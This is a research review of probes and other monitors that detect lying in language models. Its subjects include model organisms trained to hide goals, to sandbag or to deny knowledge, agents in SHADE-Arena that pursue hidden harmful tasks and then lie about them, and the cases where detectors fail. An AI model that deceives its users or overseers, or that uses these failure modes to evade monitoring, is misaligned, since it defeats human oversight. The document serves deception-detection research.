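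The benchmark's main probe was built much like Apollo's. It used the same statements under honest and deceptive instructions, and its threshold flagged 1% of Alpaca replies. Its balanced accuracy was near chance on most datasets, which at such a strict threshold usually means that the probe flags almost nothing. For example, a probe that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52.

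The hardest lies to detect were those in which the model denied knowledge it had. Al Zami and colleagues report that the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies for Llama, meaning that an honest answer scored higher than a lie about 88% of the time. A probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well, but it flagged none of the lies at the standard threshold. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it also failed on these lies because the transcripts don't show what the tested model knows.

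Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, provide a useful comparison of training data. They asked Mistral-Small-24B "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in "No" as its answer, and trained logistic probes on the activation at the last token. One version learned from separate examples of lying, while the other learned from half of the dataset on which it was tested. The AUROCs two-thirds of the way through the model were:

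| Kind of lie | Trained on separate examples | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The two versions were the same kind of classifier and read the same token, so the training data must explain the difference. The right-hand column doesn't prove that the probe detected lying, because a probe trained on one dataset can use anything that separates its lies from its honest replies, including the instruction to lie. The left-hand column is a better guide to how a probe would do on an unfamiliar lie. A more flexible classifier, which also used products of pairs of activation values, did not help. When reading the replies themselves, it had an average AUROC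 of 0.42 across the four datasets and two depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that eight earlier linear probes differed mainly in their training data.

Probes do better when trained on several kinds of lie. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all but one of Llama's datasets and tested it on the remaining one. Excluding denied knowledge, its AUROC averaged about 0.92. But when they set thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies in any of the four models.

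### Thirty-one models prompted to lie

Nearly all of this evidence came from models that were old by 2026. In June of that year, Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They built a set of about 5,000 replies to trivia questions. Each reply came with one of 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying through, for example, pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

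Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors and retrained the Apollo probe for each model. For a second probe, Did-You-Lie, they asked the model after each reply whether it had lied and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They trained this probe on questions about which country a famous city is in, with system prompts that told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Neither probe was always linear, because they chose between a difference of means, a logistic regression and a small neural network for each model.

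The other two detectors did not use activations. One was a classifier trained on how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" when answering 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The other used GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, giving it the transcript without the system prompt. The judge could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a standard index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. For the Apollo probe, balanced accuracy was 0.64 on the small Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on Qwen3.5-27B, GLM-4.7 and Gemma 4 31B. But capability doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will do on a particular model. The Apollo probe scored 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model, the same as on Llama-3.3-70B, one of the least capable. Within the Qwen3.5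 family, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.89 at 4 billion parameters to 0.95 at 27 billion, then fell to 0.86 at 122 billion.

The judge usually beat both probes, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.92 on most of the newer models. On Llama-3.3-70B and older Gemma models, it scored only 0.52 to 0.60. The chain of thought probably explains much of the difference, since those older models don't write one.

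### Thirteen models trained to lie

A system prompt that tells the model to lie could affect the activations separately from the lying itself. The lies that matter most for safety might come from a model's training rather than from an instruction in the conversation. Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They gave the original model a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour and collected its replies. Another model lightly edited the replies, and the researchers then trained the original model on them without the system prompt.

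Some of these models treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. One model that treats its user as a woman used feminine endings when asked to translate an account of a trip to the bakery into French. Others invent citations, promote themselves over competing models, or deliberately get mathematics questions wrong in English. To check that the models held the relevant beliefs, the team kept only the replies whose chain of thought clearly showed the belief.

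Each test asked a model about its hidden behaviour, where a denial is a lie, and about behaviours it didn't have, where a denial is honest. For comparison, the table also gives the detectors' median scores when the corresponding original models were prompted to lie:

| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
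| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because it reads the chain of thought and the team's check favoured beliefs that showed there.

The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.75, but the Apollo probe's decisions were close to guessing. Its threshold came from ordinary requests and did not suit questions about hidden behaviour. A better threshold would have helped, but with an AUROC of 0.75, a randomly chosen honest denial still outscores a randomly chosen lie a quarter of the time.

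The Apollo probe may have failed because of the kind of lie rather than the training. Cooney and colleagues tested the detectors again on the original Qwen 3.5 27B, using the system prompt for hiding the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it fails on this kind of lie even when a prompt causes it. Here and in the hardest part of Liars' Bench, the model denies knowing something, whereas the probe learned from true and false statements about the world. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training does seem to make the lie harder for that probe to detect.

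More varied training data did not improve the Apollo probe's overall performance on prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues replaced its training examples with a broader set from another research team. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains on some models and losses on others.

### FIBS and four kinds of probe

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results. The team's organisation, FAR.AI, had assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. Nearly all of these falsehoods contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes, and the same data can train probes for any model. About three-quarters of the transcripts consist of material from an existing dataset followed by a question such as "Did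 you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Most of the text did not come from the models the team probed.

The team trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest, the linear ensemble, fits a separate logistic regression at each layer and averages the six results. A second ensemble replaces each regression with a small neural network. Both ensembles use only the last token of the reply. The other two probes combine information across the layers and across all the tokens of the last exchange. The covariance probe measures how activations vary together from token to token, and the axial probe is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers.

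To score a transcript, they usually added a follow-up question, scored it with "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and subtracted one probe score from the other. This can fix the kind of threshold problem that hurt the Apollo probe. Suppose a lying answer scores 4 and the truthful one scores 1, and an unfamiliar type of conversation adds 10 to both. The lying answer's raw score rises from 4 to 14, but the difference is still 3. The linear ensemble benefits less because it converts its scores to probabilities before subtracting. At 14 and 11, both probabilities are almost exactly 1, so their difference is close to 0.

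### Catching agents in the act

The main tests used AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a command line. In SHADE-Arena, the user gives an agent an ordinary task, and in half of the runs the system prompt also gives it a hidden harmful one, such as sending money to an outsider. After each step, the team asked "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Once the agent had begun the hidden task, answering "No" would be a lie. The probes had to distinguish the steps where "No" would be a lie from earlier steps and from honest runs.

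The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a similar test with system-administration tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The comparison is not quite even, because the text monitors did not see the system prompt with the hidden task, while the agent's activations presumably reflected it. But a probe that detected only the hidden instruction would also have flagged the steps before the agent acted on it, which counted as false positives.

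On most of the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the exception. The table compares it with Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra on SHADE-Arena, where the detection rate is the share of hidden-task steps that a probe flags when it also flags 1% of the other steps:

| Probe | Parameters (Kimi K3) | AUROC (Kimi K3) | Detection rate (Kimi K3) | Detection rate (Nemotron-3 Ultra) |
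|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 43,014 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Neural-network ensemble | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |

On Kimi K3, the covariance probe's AUROC was 0.09 higher than the linear ensemble's, and it caught almost four times as many steps. Parameter count alone can't explain this, because the neural-network ensemble has the most parameters and did much worse than the axial and covariance probes. Reading more tokens and combining the layers seems to matter more. On Nemotron-3 Ultra the order was reversed, and the linear ensemble caught the most steps. So linear probes are not always too weak to detect lying.

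The tests may also understate what a linear probe can do. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four learning rates, and the linear probes' error was still falling at the highest one, so a wider search would probably have improved them. But all the detection rates in the table are optimistic, because the team set each threshold on the same steps it used for testing. In practice, a developer would have to set the threshold before knowing which steps were honest.

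### Following a hint, and asking the model

The cue-following test checks for a lie that the transcript doesn't reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model always chose the same answer, which they took as its belief. They then added a hint from a supposed answer key and kept only the replies that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The hint agreed with the model's belief only some of the time. Finally, they asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", and "Yes" was a lie if the hint had changed the answer.

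The axial and covariance probes consistently beat the two ensembles on this test. With a threshold that flagged 5% of honest transcripts in FIBS, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies on all but the two weakest models, and flagged at most 7% of honest replies. Unless the transcript included the model's reasoning, neither ensemble caught more than 42% of the lies on any model. The larger probes' advantage may not come from detecting lies as such. Capable models are usually right about questions they answer consistently, so a probe that recognised wrong answers could also do well.

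The team also tried a baseline that needs no probe. After "Did you respond truthfully?", the self-report score is

log p(No) − log p(Yes)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each reply. A model may be more likely to say "Yes" in every case and still be less sure of it after a lie, and the score can pick this up. On the cue-following test, the self-report and the axial probe both scored near the maximum for Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. On the team's tests of hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.91 for both. Al Zami and colleagues describe a lie-detection competition in which the best entry with access to a model's internals scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

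A trained probe therefore has to detect lying better than asking the model does. In the agent tests, with 1% false positives, the best probe on each of the three largest agents caught more hidden-task steps than the self-report. Asking is also less reliable with some models. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, its answers falsely confirmed them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

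### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues concluded that probes do poorly on models trained to lie, while Hollinsworth and colleagues called their own probes highly effective on such models. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two teams' probes on the seven types of lying model that Cooney and colleagues had built. The Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, and the axial probe had 0.94. A single-layer linear probe trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer.

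At the best layer, switching from a linear probe to the axial probe accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The other 0.11 or so comes from the other changes, including the training data, the test questions and where the probe read the reply. At the worst layer, the linear probe did no better than Did-You-Lie, and the axial design accounts for the whole gap. The team chose the best layer after seeing the results, so the other changes may actually contribute less.

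The larger design matters less when a follow-up question is added. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the chain of thought and asked "Did you respond truthfully?", the linear ensemble had a median AUROC of 0.90 on hidden goals, and the axial probe had 0.91. This is good evidence that a nearly linear detector can work on models trained to lie.

It is less clear what makes FIBS good training data. On SHADE-Arena with Qwen3.5-397B, increasing the number of transcripts from 39,000 to about 153,000 improved the linear ensemble's AUROC by only 0.003 and the axial probe's by 0.010. With 39,000 transcripts, drawing them from 28 families instead of 14 changed the average by at most 0.005. The variety of the lies may therefore matter less than the similarity between training and test, since most FIBS transcripts and most of the tests end with a question about honesty.

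The choice of measure also makes the disagreement look bigger than it is. Cooney and colleagues emphasised balanced accuracy at a threshold set using ordinary requests, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasised AUROC. The axial probe detected a median of 40% of the lies about hidden goals at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69, not far above the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for Did-You-Lie.

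## What does a lie-detecting probe respond to?

A probe that scores lies higher than honest replies may be responding to lying itself, a mismatch between what the model believes and what it says. But the lies in a test set usually have other things in common, and the probe may be responding to one of those instead. The system prompt may have told the model to lie, the text may contain words that give the lie away, the model may be playing a dishonest character, or the conversation may just be unusual. A probe that responds to one of these features will miss lies without it and flag honest replies that have it.

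### The instruction to lie

The Apollo probe may well be responding to the instruction, because its training data do not contrast lies with truths. Each shortened statement, such as "The blue whale is the", appears once with the honest instruction and once with the deceptive one, so the probe can distinguish the two versions only by the instruction's effect.

For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and none of the other factors accounted for more than 3%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions accounted for 71.0%.

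They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive. A simpler interpretation is that each probe learns to detect the state its training instructions put the model in, so it works on lies that produce a similar state. On a dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, training with the original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697.

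There is also evidence that lie-detecting probes react to anything unusual. Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. They also cite a 2024 analysis in which Levy described similar classifiers as separating factual recall from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

Neither explanation accounts for the best results, because the probes in Hollinsworth and colleagues' agent tests did not flag every step that followed the hidden instruction.

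### Words that give the behaviour away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The text in these tests can reveal the behaviour, for instance when the system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it in its reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers then trained model organisms that show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

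An AUROC of 0.51 is no better than guessing, as we would expect if the probe had depended on the words. But training also changes a model's activations, so an old probe may no longer fit them. A model trained to give wrong answers may also do so without representing that it is underperforming, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect. The drop after filtering is better evidence that the probes relied on text, because it was measured without changing the model.

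*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a more extreme case for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words took AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Probes with no information would have scored about 0.5, so these probes must have usually ranked malicious requests below harmless ones. They clearly depended on the removed words, but the activations may still have contained other information about intent.

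A cleaner test compares lies and honest replies with identical wording. Al Zami and colleagues did this with the Liars' Bench dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a persona direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, a direction based on characters who falsely deny knowledge flagged 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials but none of the honest replies that claimed to know the answer, so it was detecting denials, whether true or false. Its balanced accuracy was still 0.91 because only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies were denials.

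Among the 190 Llama replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. Random directions also reached this range, and 2.5% of them scored above 0.733. In Mistral, one of the three persona directions scored 0.784, above the corresponding threshold of 0.755 for random directions.

Even where persona directions rank lies well, they may be responding to a character's manner. With the knowledge denials left out, a direction built from sycophantic and anti-sycophantic characters, with no deceptive ones, averaged 0.936 on the Llama datasets. That is slightly better than the 0.917 average for the direction built from the full set of deceptive characters.

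Steering experiments gave similar results. Al Zami and colleagues put Llama in 27 role-play scenarios with an unfavourable fact to hide. Adding a persona direction reduced Llama's average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding an ordinary lie probe's direction had no clear effect. The steered replies took on the deceptive characters' manner, so the persona direction may have reduced disclosure by changing Llama's speaking style. The scores also come from one AI reader and one steering strength.

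### The same denial from two models

The best evidence that probes respond to more than the text comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They tested a probe on two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denials are lies. The researchers removed the chain of thought, which left transcripts with the same structure and no instruction to lie. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

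This result came from the axial probe, a small transformer, so it does not show that a linear probe could do the same. A related test suggests that one might. When the organism with the goal denied its own goal and several it didn't have, both the axial probe and the linear ensemble had AUROCs that round to 1.00.

The two tests have different weaknesses. In the first, the lies and the honest denials come from different models, so the probe could separate them using any consistent difference between the models' activations. But the probe learned from FIBS transcripts, not from examples of the two models, so such a difference would match what it learned about lying only by chance. The second test uses a single model, but the lies and the honest denials answer questions about different goals. Unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced almost perfect scores in both tests.

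### One lying direction or many?

Even with perfect labels and wording, a linear probe can still fail to detect lies. Suppose a model records whether it believes a statement (1 if it does, −1 if not) and whether its reply asserts the statement (1) or denies it (−1). The reply is a lie when the two numbers differ. The four combinations form a square with the lies at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the lies from the honest replies. A linear probe can therefore detect lies in general only if the model also computes the mismatch and stores it in a form the probe can read.

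Without that, a linear probe can still detect lies that all take the same form. If every lie denies information the model has, the probe can add a signal for having the information to a signal for denying it and flag the replies where the sum is high.

Al Zami and colleagues built a detector of this kind. They gave Llama 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They filled in the same denials after every question and took the difference of means between the two sets as a "knowledge direction". On these identically worded replies, the direction scored 0.793, above the 0.733 mark for random directions. The same method worked in Mistral (0.840 against 0.755), barely worked in Qwen (0.602 against 0.584) and failed in Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test.

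The knowledge direction detects whether the model knows something, not whether it is lying. It may also detect the type of question, since a text-only classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. Adding the knowledge direction to a persona direction raised AUROC by 0.066 on the identical Llama replies, but did not clearly change the average over Llama's five datasets. Separating knowledge from persona therefore helps detect one type of lie, but there is little evidence so far that it produces a general lie detector.

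In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for more than one lying direction. They asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained a probe to tell the arguments apart. Then they used INLP to remove the probe's direction and train a new probe, repeating this until new probes were no better than guessing. They had to remove about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

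This does not mean that there are a hundred kinds of lying, because imprecise probes can take many rounds to remove a single difference. Suppose the two groups of arguments differ along only one direction, but noise in the training data makes the first probe point 60 degrees away from it. Removing the probe's direction leaves sin 60°, or 87%, of the distance between the groups. If every later probe is equally far off from the remaining difference, reducing the distance to about a tenth takes 16 rounds. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is true deception.

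Natarajan and colleagues provide better evidence of variety. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe built from the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen using separate examples, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best targeted pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. They made this last choice using the test results, so some of the gain is luck. But in experiments with synthetic data, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the original probe.

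Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. Probes trained on part of a test dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases, so here too the problem was that the direction did not transfer. Some of that variety may come from differences in the instructions and scenarios rather than in the lies.

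### How do researchers know that a reply is a lie?

All these tests depend on labels, and the labels may be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress. Cooney and colleagues apply their argument to lying as follows:

1. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false.
2. To label a reply as a lie, researchers must show that the model believed otherwise when it replied.
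3. They can't observe beliefs, so they infer them from what the model says in other situations, its written reasoning, its activations or its training.
4. Working out what a model believes when its reply says the opposite is itself lie detection.

A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect. A probe's good score on it is weak evidence that the probe would detect lies that all existing methods miss.

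The tests are still useful despite this circularity, because researchers can establish what a model believes in one situation and test the probe in another. If a model always answers a question correctly when nothing is at stake and then answers wrongly under pressure, the probe has to detect the lie without access to the earlier answers. This assumes that the pressure hasn't changed the model's belief. But Smith and colleagues found that prompts sometimes seem to change what a model believes, and if the pressure has done so, the wrong answer is sincere.

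A false reply can also be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead is probably not thinking about what the predator will conclude. Similarly, Smith and colleagues argue that a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test for a reflex by changing the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door to be let out, and keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, is probably repeating a habit and not planning a trick. The distinction between reflex and intent matters most for strategic deception, which is Smith and colleagues' target and requires a goal as well as a belief.

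Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of open model organisms. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models showed the intended behaviour. One of those teams wrote that its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If that is also true of the sandbagging models in the leakage study, a perfect lie detector should get an AUROC of about 0.51 on them.

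For three other families, the evidence could not rule out a learned reflex. The best evidence concerned models trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman and to deny it. Their developers had tested them on questions where gender mattered but nobody asked about it. On new questions of this type, a version trained to assume a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own versions assumed the intended gender 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Some questions could be answered without assuming a gender, so even a model with a firm belief would score below 100%.

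These doubts matter more for some uses of a probe than for others. Cooney and colleagues point out that a probe can help an audit even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. Claiming that a model almost certainly does not believe it has some harmful goal requires much stronger evidence.

### Does a model believe the part it plays?

Role-play is a common way of getting models to lie, and it makes their beliefs especially hard to judge. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Then they scored claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

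Training Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of such claims by 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the claims. So under light role-play, the model still seems to represent its character's mistaken claims as false. By the definition above it is lying, though few people would call an actor a liar. A probe that flags the role-play may be detecting a real mismatch between what the model says and what it represents as true, but a developer looking for dangerous deception would count it as a false alarm.

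Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger change in models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples causes bad behaviour on many other subjects. After training on bad medical advice, Llama's scores rose by 0.28 for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. Llama defended 56% of a broader set of false claims. The 0.28 rise is only about a quarter of the distance from false to true, and the probe may measure how plausible a statement seems to the model instead of whether the model believes it. But if part of the rise reflects a change in belief, a lie detector should become less likely to flag those claims.

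### Two disputed denials

Hollinsworth and colleagues made one model organism whose goal depends on a single line in the system prompt. If that line describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers a user who asks about AI chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out such chips. If it describes the user as a free customer, the model behaves like the original Qwen3.6-27B. On test questions, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free ones. It tells both kinds of customer that it has no hidden goal.

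The axial probe separated the enterprise denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7%. For the free customers, the AUROC fell to 75%, and at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest replies, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. If belief belongs to the model as a whole, these denials are lies that the probe missed, because the goal is still in the weights and returns when one line changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest instead that the persona for free customers "believes" it has no such goal.

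A password test supports their view. The model had learned to reveal its goal when a user gave a certain password. The password worked in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations but only 1 of 100 free ones, so the goal was rarely accessible to the free persona. The probe's low scores may therefore be correct. Even so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would probably have concluded that it had no hidden goal.

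The other hard case is the model that deliberately answers mathematics questions wrong when they are in English, and denies doing so. The axial probe had an AUROC of only 63% on these denials, and caught 5% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had a higher AUROC, 80%, but caught only 6%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when someone simply asks. When they added an earlier turn in which the model got an English mathematics question wrong, the probe's AUROC rose to 93%.

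Clues in the conversation could also explain this rise. In the new test, the lies follow a wrong mathematics answer, while the honest denials follow ordinary answers to other kinds of question. The wrong answer is evidence that the denial after it is false, and the leakage study removed this kind of clue. The model's written reasoning also suggests that it had the belief all along. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials whose reasoning showed the hidden goal. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. The reasoning tended to use phrases like "I am trained to" instead of "I do", which Hollinsworth and colleagues think may have confused the probe.

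Researchers can reasonably doubt a label when two different detectors contradict it. But if they can reject the label whenever a probe misses a lie, no result can count against the probe. To avoid this, they would need to decide what counts as evidence of belief before seeing the probe's scores.

### Harm without a lie

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some harmful models, because they may believe what they say and so not be lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested probes on a toy task with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. It found that the probes caught models whose hostile behaviour conflicted with their idea of being helpful, but mostly missed models trained to treat the same behaviour as justified.

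## Do censoring models still carry the answer they withhold?

Chinese developers train their models to follow the official line on subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. These models therefore make false statements without researchers having to train them to. The statements may be lies, if the model has the true account and withholds it. But training may instead have taught the model the official account, in which case a lie detector should not react.

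Frank's probes could detect when a question's topic was sensitive. Detecting a false answer is a different task, because truthful and false answers about Tiananmen have the same topic.

### Facts that come out under other conditions

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested what censored models know with 90 questions on 12 topics. They preferred questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely over ones it always refused. To build a set of reference facts, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, answer each question 20 times. They kept the claims that recurred at least three times and passed a check by another model. This gave over 1,500 facts, such as that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996.

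Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking then answered each question ten times. About 37% of the larger model's answers and 45% of the smaller one's contradicted at least one reference fact, but other answers to the same questions were sometimes correct. In the table, a fact counts as stated if the ten answers gave it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

| Model | Facts stated | Facts contradicted | Facts never mentioned |
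|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B after honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |

The honesty training used conversations in which an assistant says whether its previous reply was honest. None were about the censored topics, so they could not have taught the smaller model the facts it began to state. The focus on honesty may not explain the improvement, since training on an ordinary set of chat replies also helped. After DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rewrote those replies, training on them no longer helped. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that the original replies had passed on non-Chinese values.

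Changing only the prompt gives better evidence that the facts were already in the model, because it leaves the weights unchanged. It raised the share of facts the smaller model stated to as much as 61%, and the share DeepSeek-R1 stated from 26% to as much as 92%.

### A probe that never saw a political question

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a probe could distinguish the false answers from the true ones. They trained it much like the Apollo probe, on 306 pairs of statements unrelated to politics. In one pair, the model says that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. Again, the two copies differ only in the instruction's effect.

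The simplest alternative was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. The table also includes results from asking the model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased, and from having GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers.

| Detector | Qwen3-32B: untruthful flagged | Truthful flagged | Balanced accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful flagged | Truthful flagged | Balanced accuracy |
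|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Model judges "another model's" answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Model asked about its own answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |

On the larger model, the probe was clearly worse than self-judgement. Its threshold was meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, but the probe flagged 43% of truthful answers about censored topics. It may have been responding to the topic as well as to falsehood.

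On the smaller model, the probe and self-judgement tied, but the comparison is based on very few truthful answers. The published percentages are consistent with 31 truthful answers, of which the probe would have wrongly flagged one and self-judgement nine.

Another concern is that the probe was chosen partly using answers on censored topics. Casademunt and colleagues tried ten pairs of instructions at every layer and used three evaluation sets to pick the best combination. One set contained answers to ten questions on the censored topics, separate from the 90 test questions, which played no part in the choice. Even after this selection, the probe's AUROC on the answers to those ten questions was only about 0.55 in both models.

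That is hard to reconcile with the smaller model's test result. There, 68.7% of untruthful answers scored above the threshold and 96.8% of truthful ones scored below it, so the untruthful answer scored higher in at least 0.687 × 0.968, or 66%, of all pairs of one untruthful and one truthful answer. This means the probe's AUROC on the test answers was at least 0.66. Ten questions may be too few to measure AUROC well, particularly as the smaller model gave very few truthful answers to them.

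The labels also favour self-judgement. An answer counted as untruthful if it scored at most 50 out of 100 for honesty and stated at most half of the reference facts, so an evasive answer could qualify without containing a false statement. The self-judgement prompt asked explicitly about evasion. Casademunt and colleagues report that stricter and looser definitions did not change the overall pattern of results.

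### The censorship test in FIBS

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions to test the four probes they had trained on FIBS, without retraining them on political answers. The models were Kimi K3 and five sizes of Qwen3.5. As in their other tests, they scored each answer through a follow-up question about its truthfulness. All four probes, including the linear ensemble, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, a 2-billion-parameter model on which they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The self-report baseline scored 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3.

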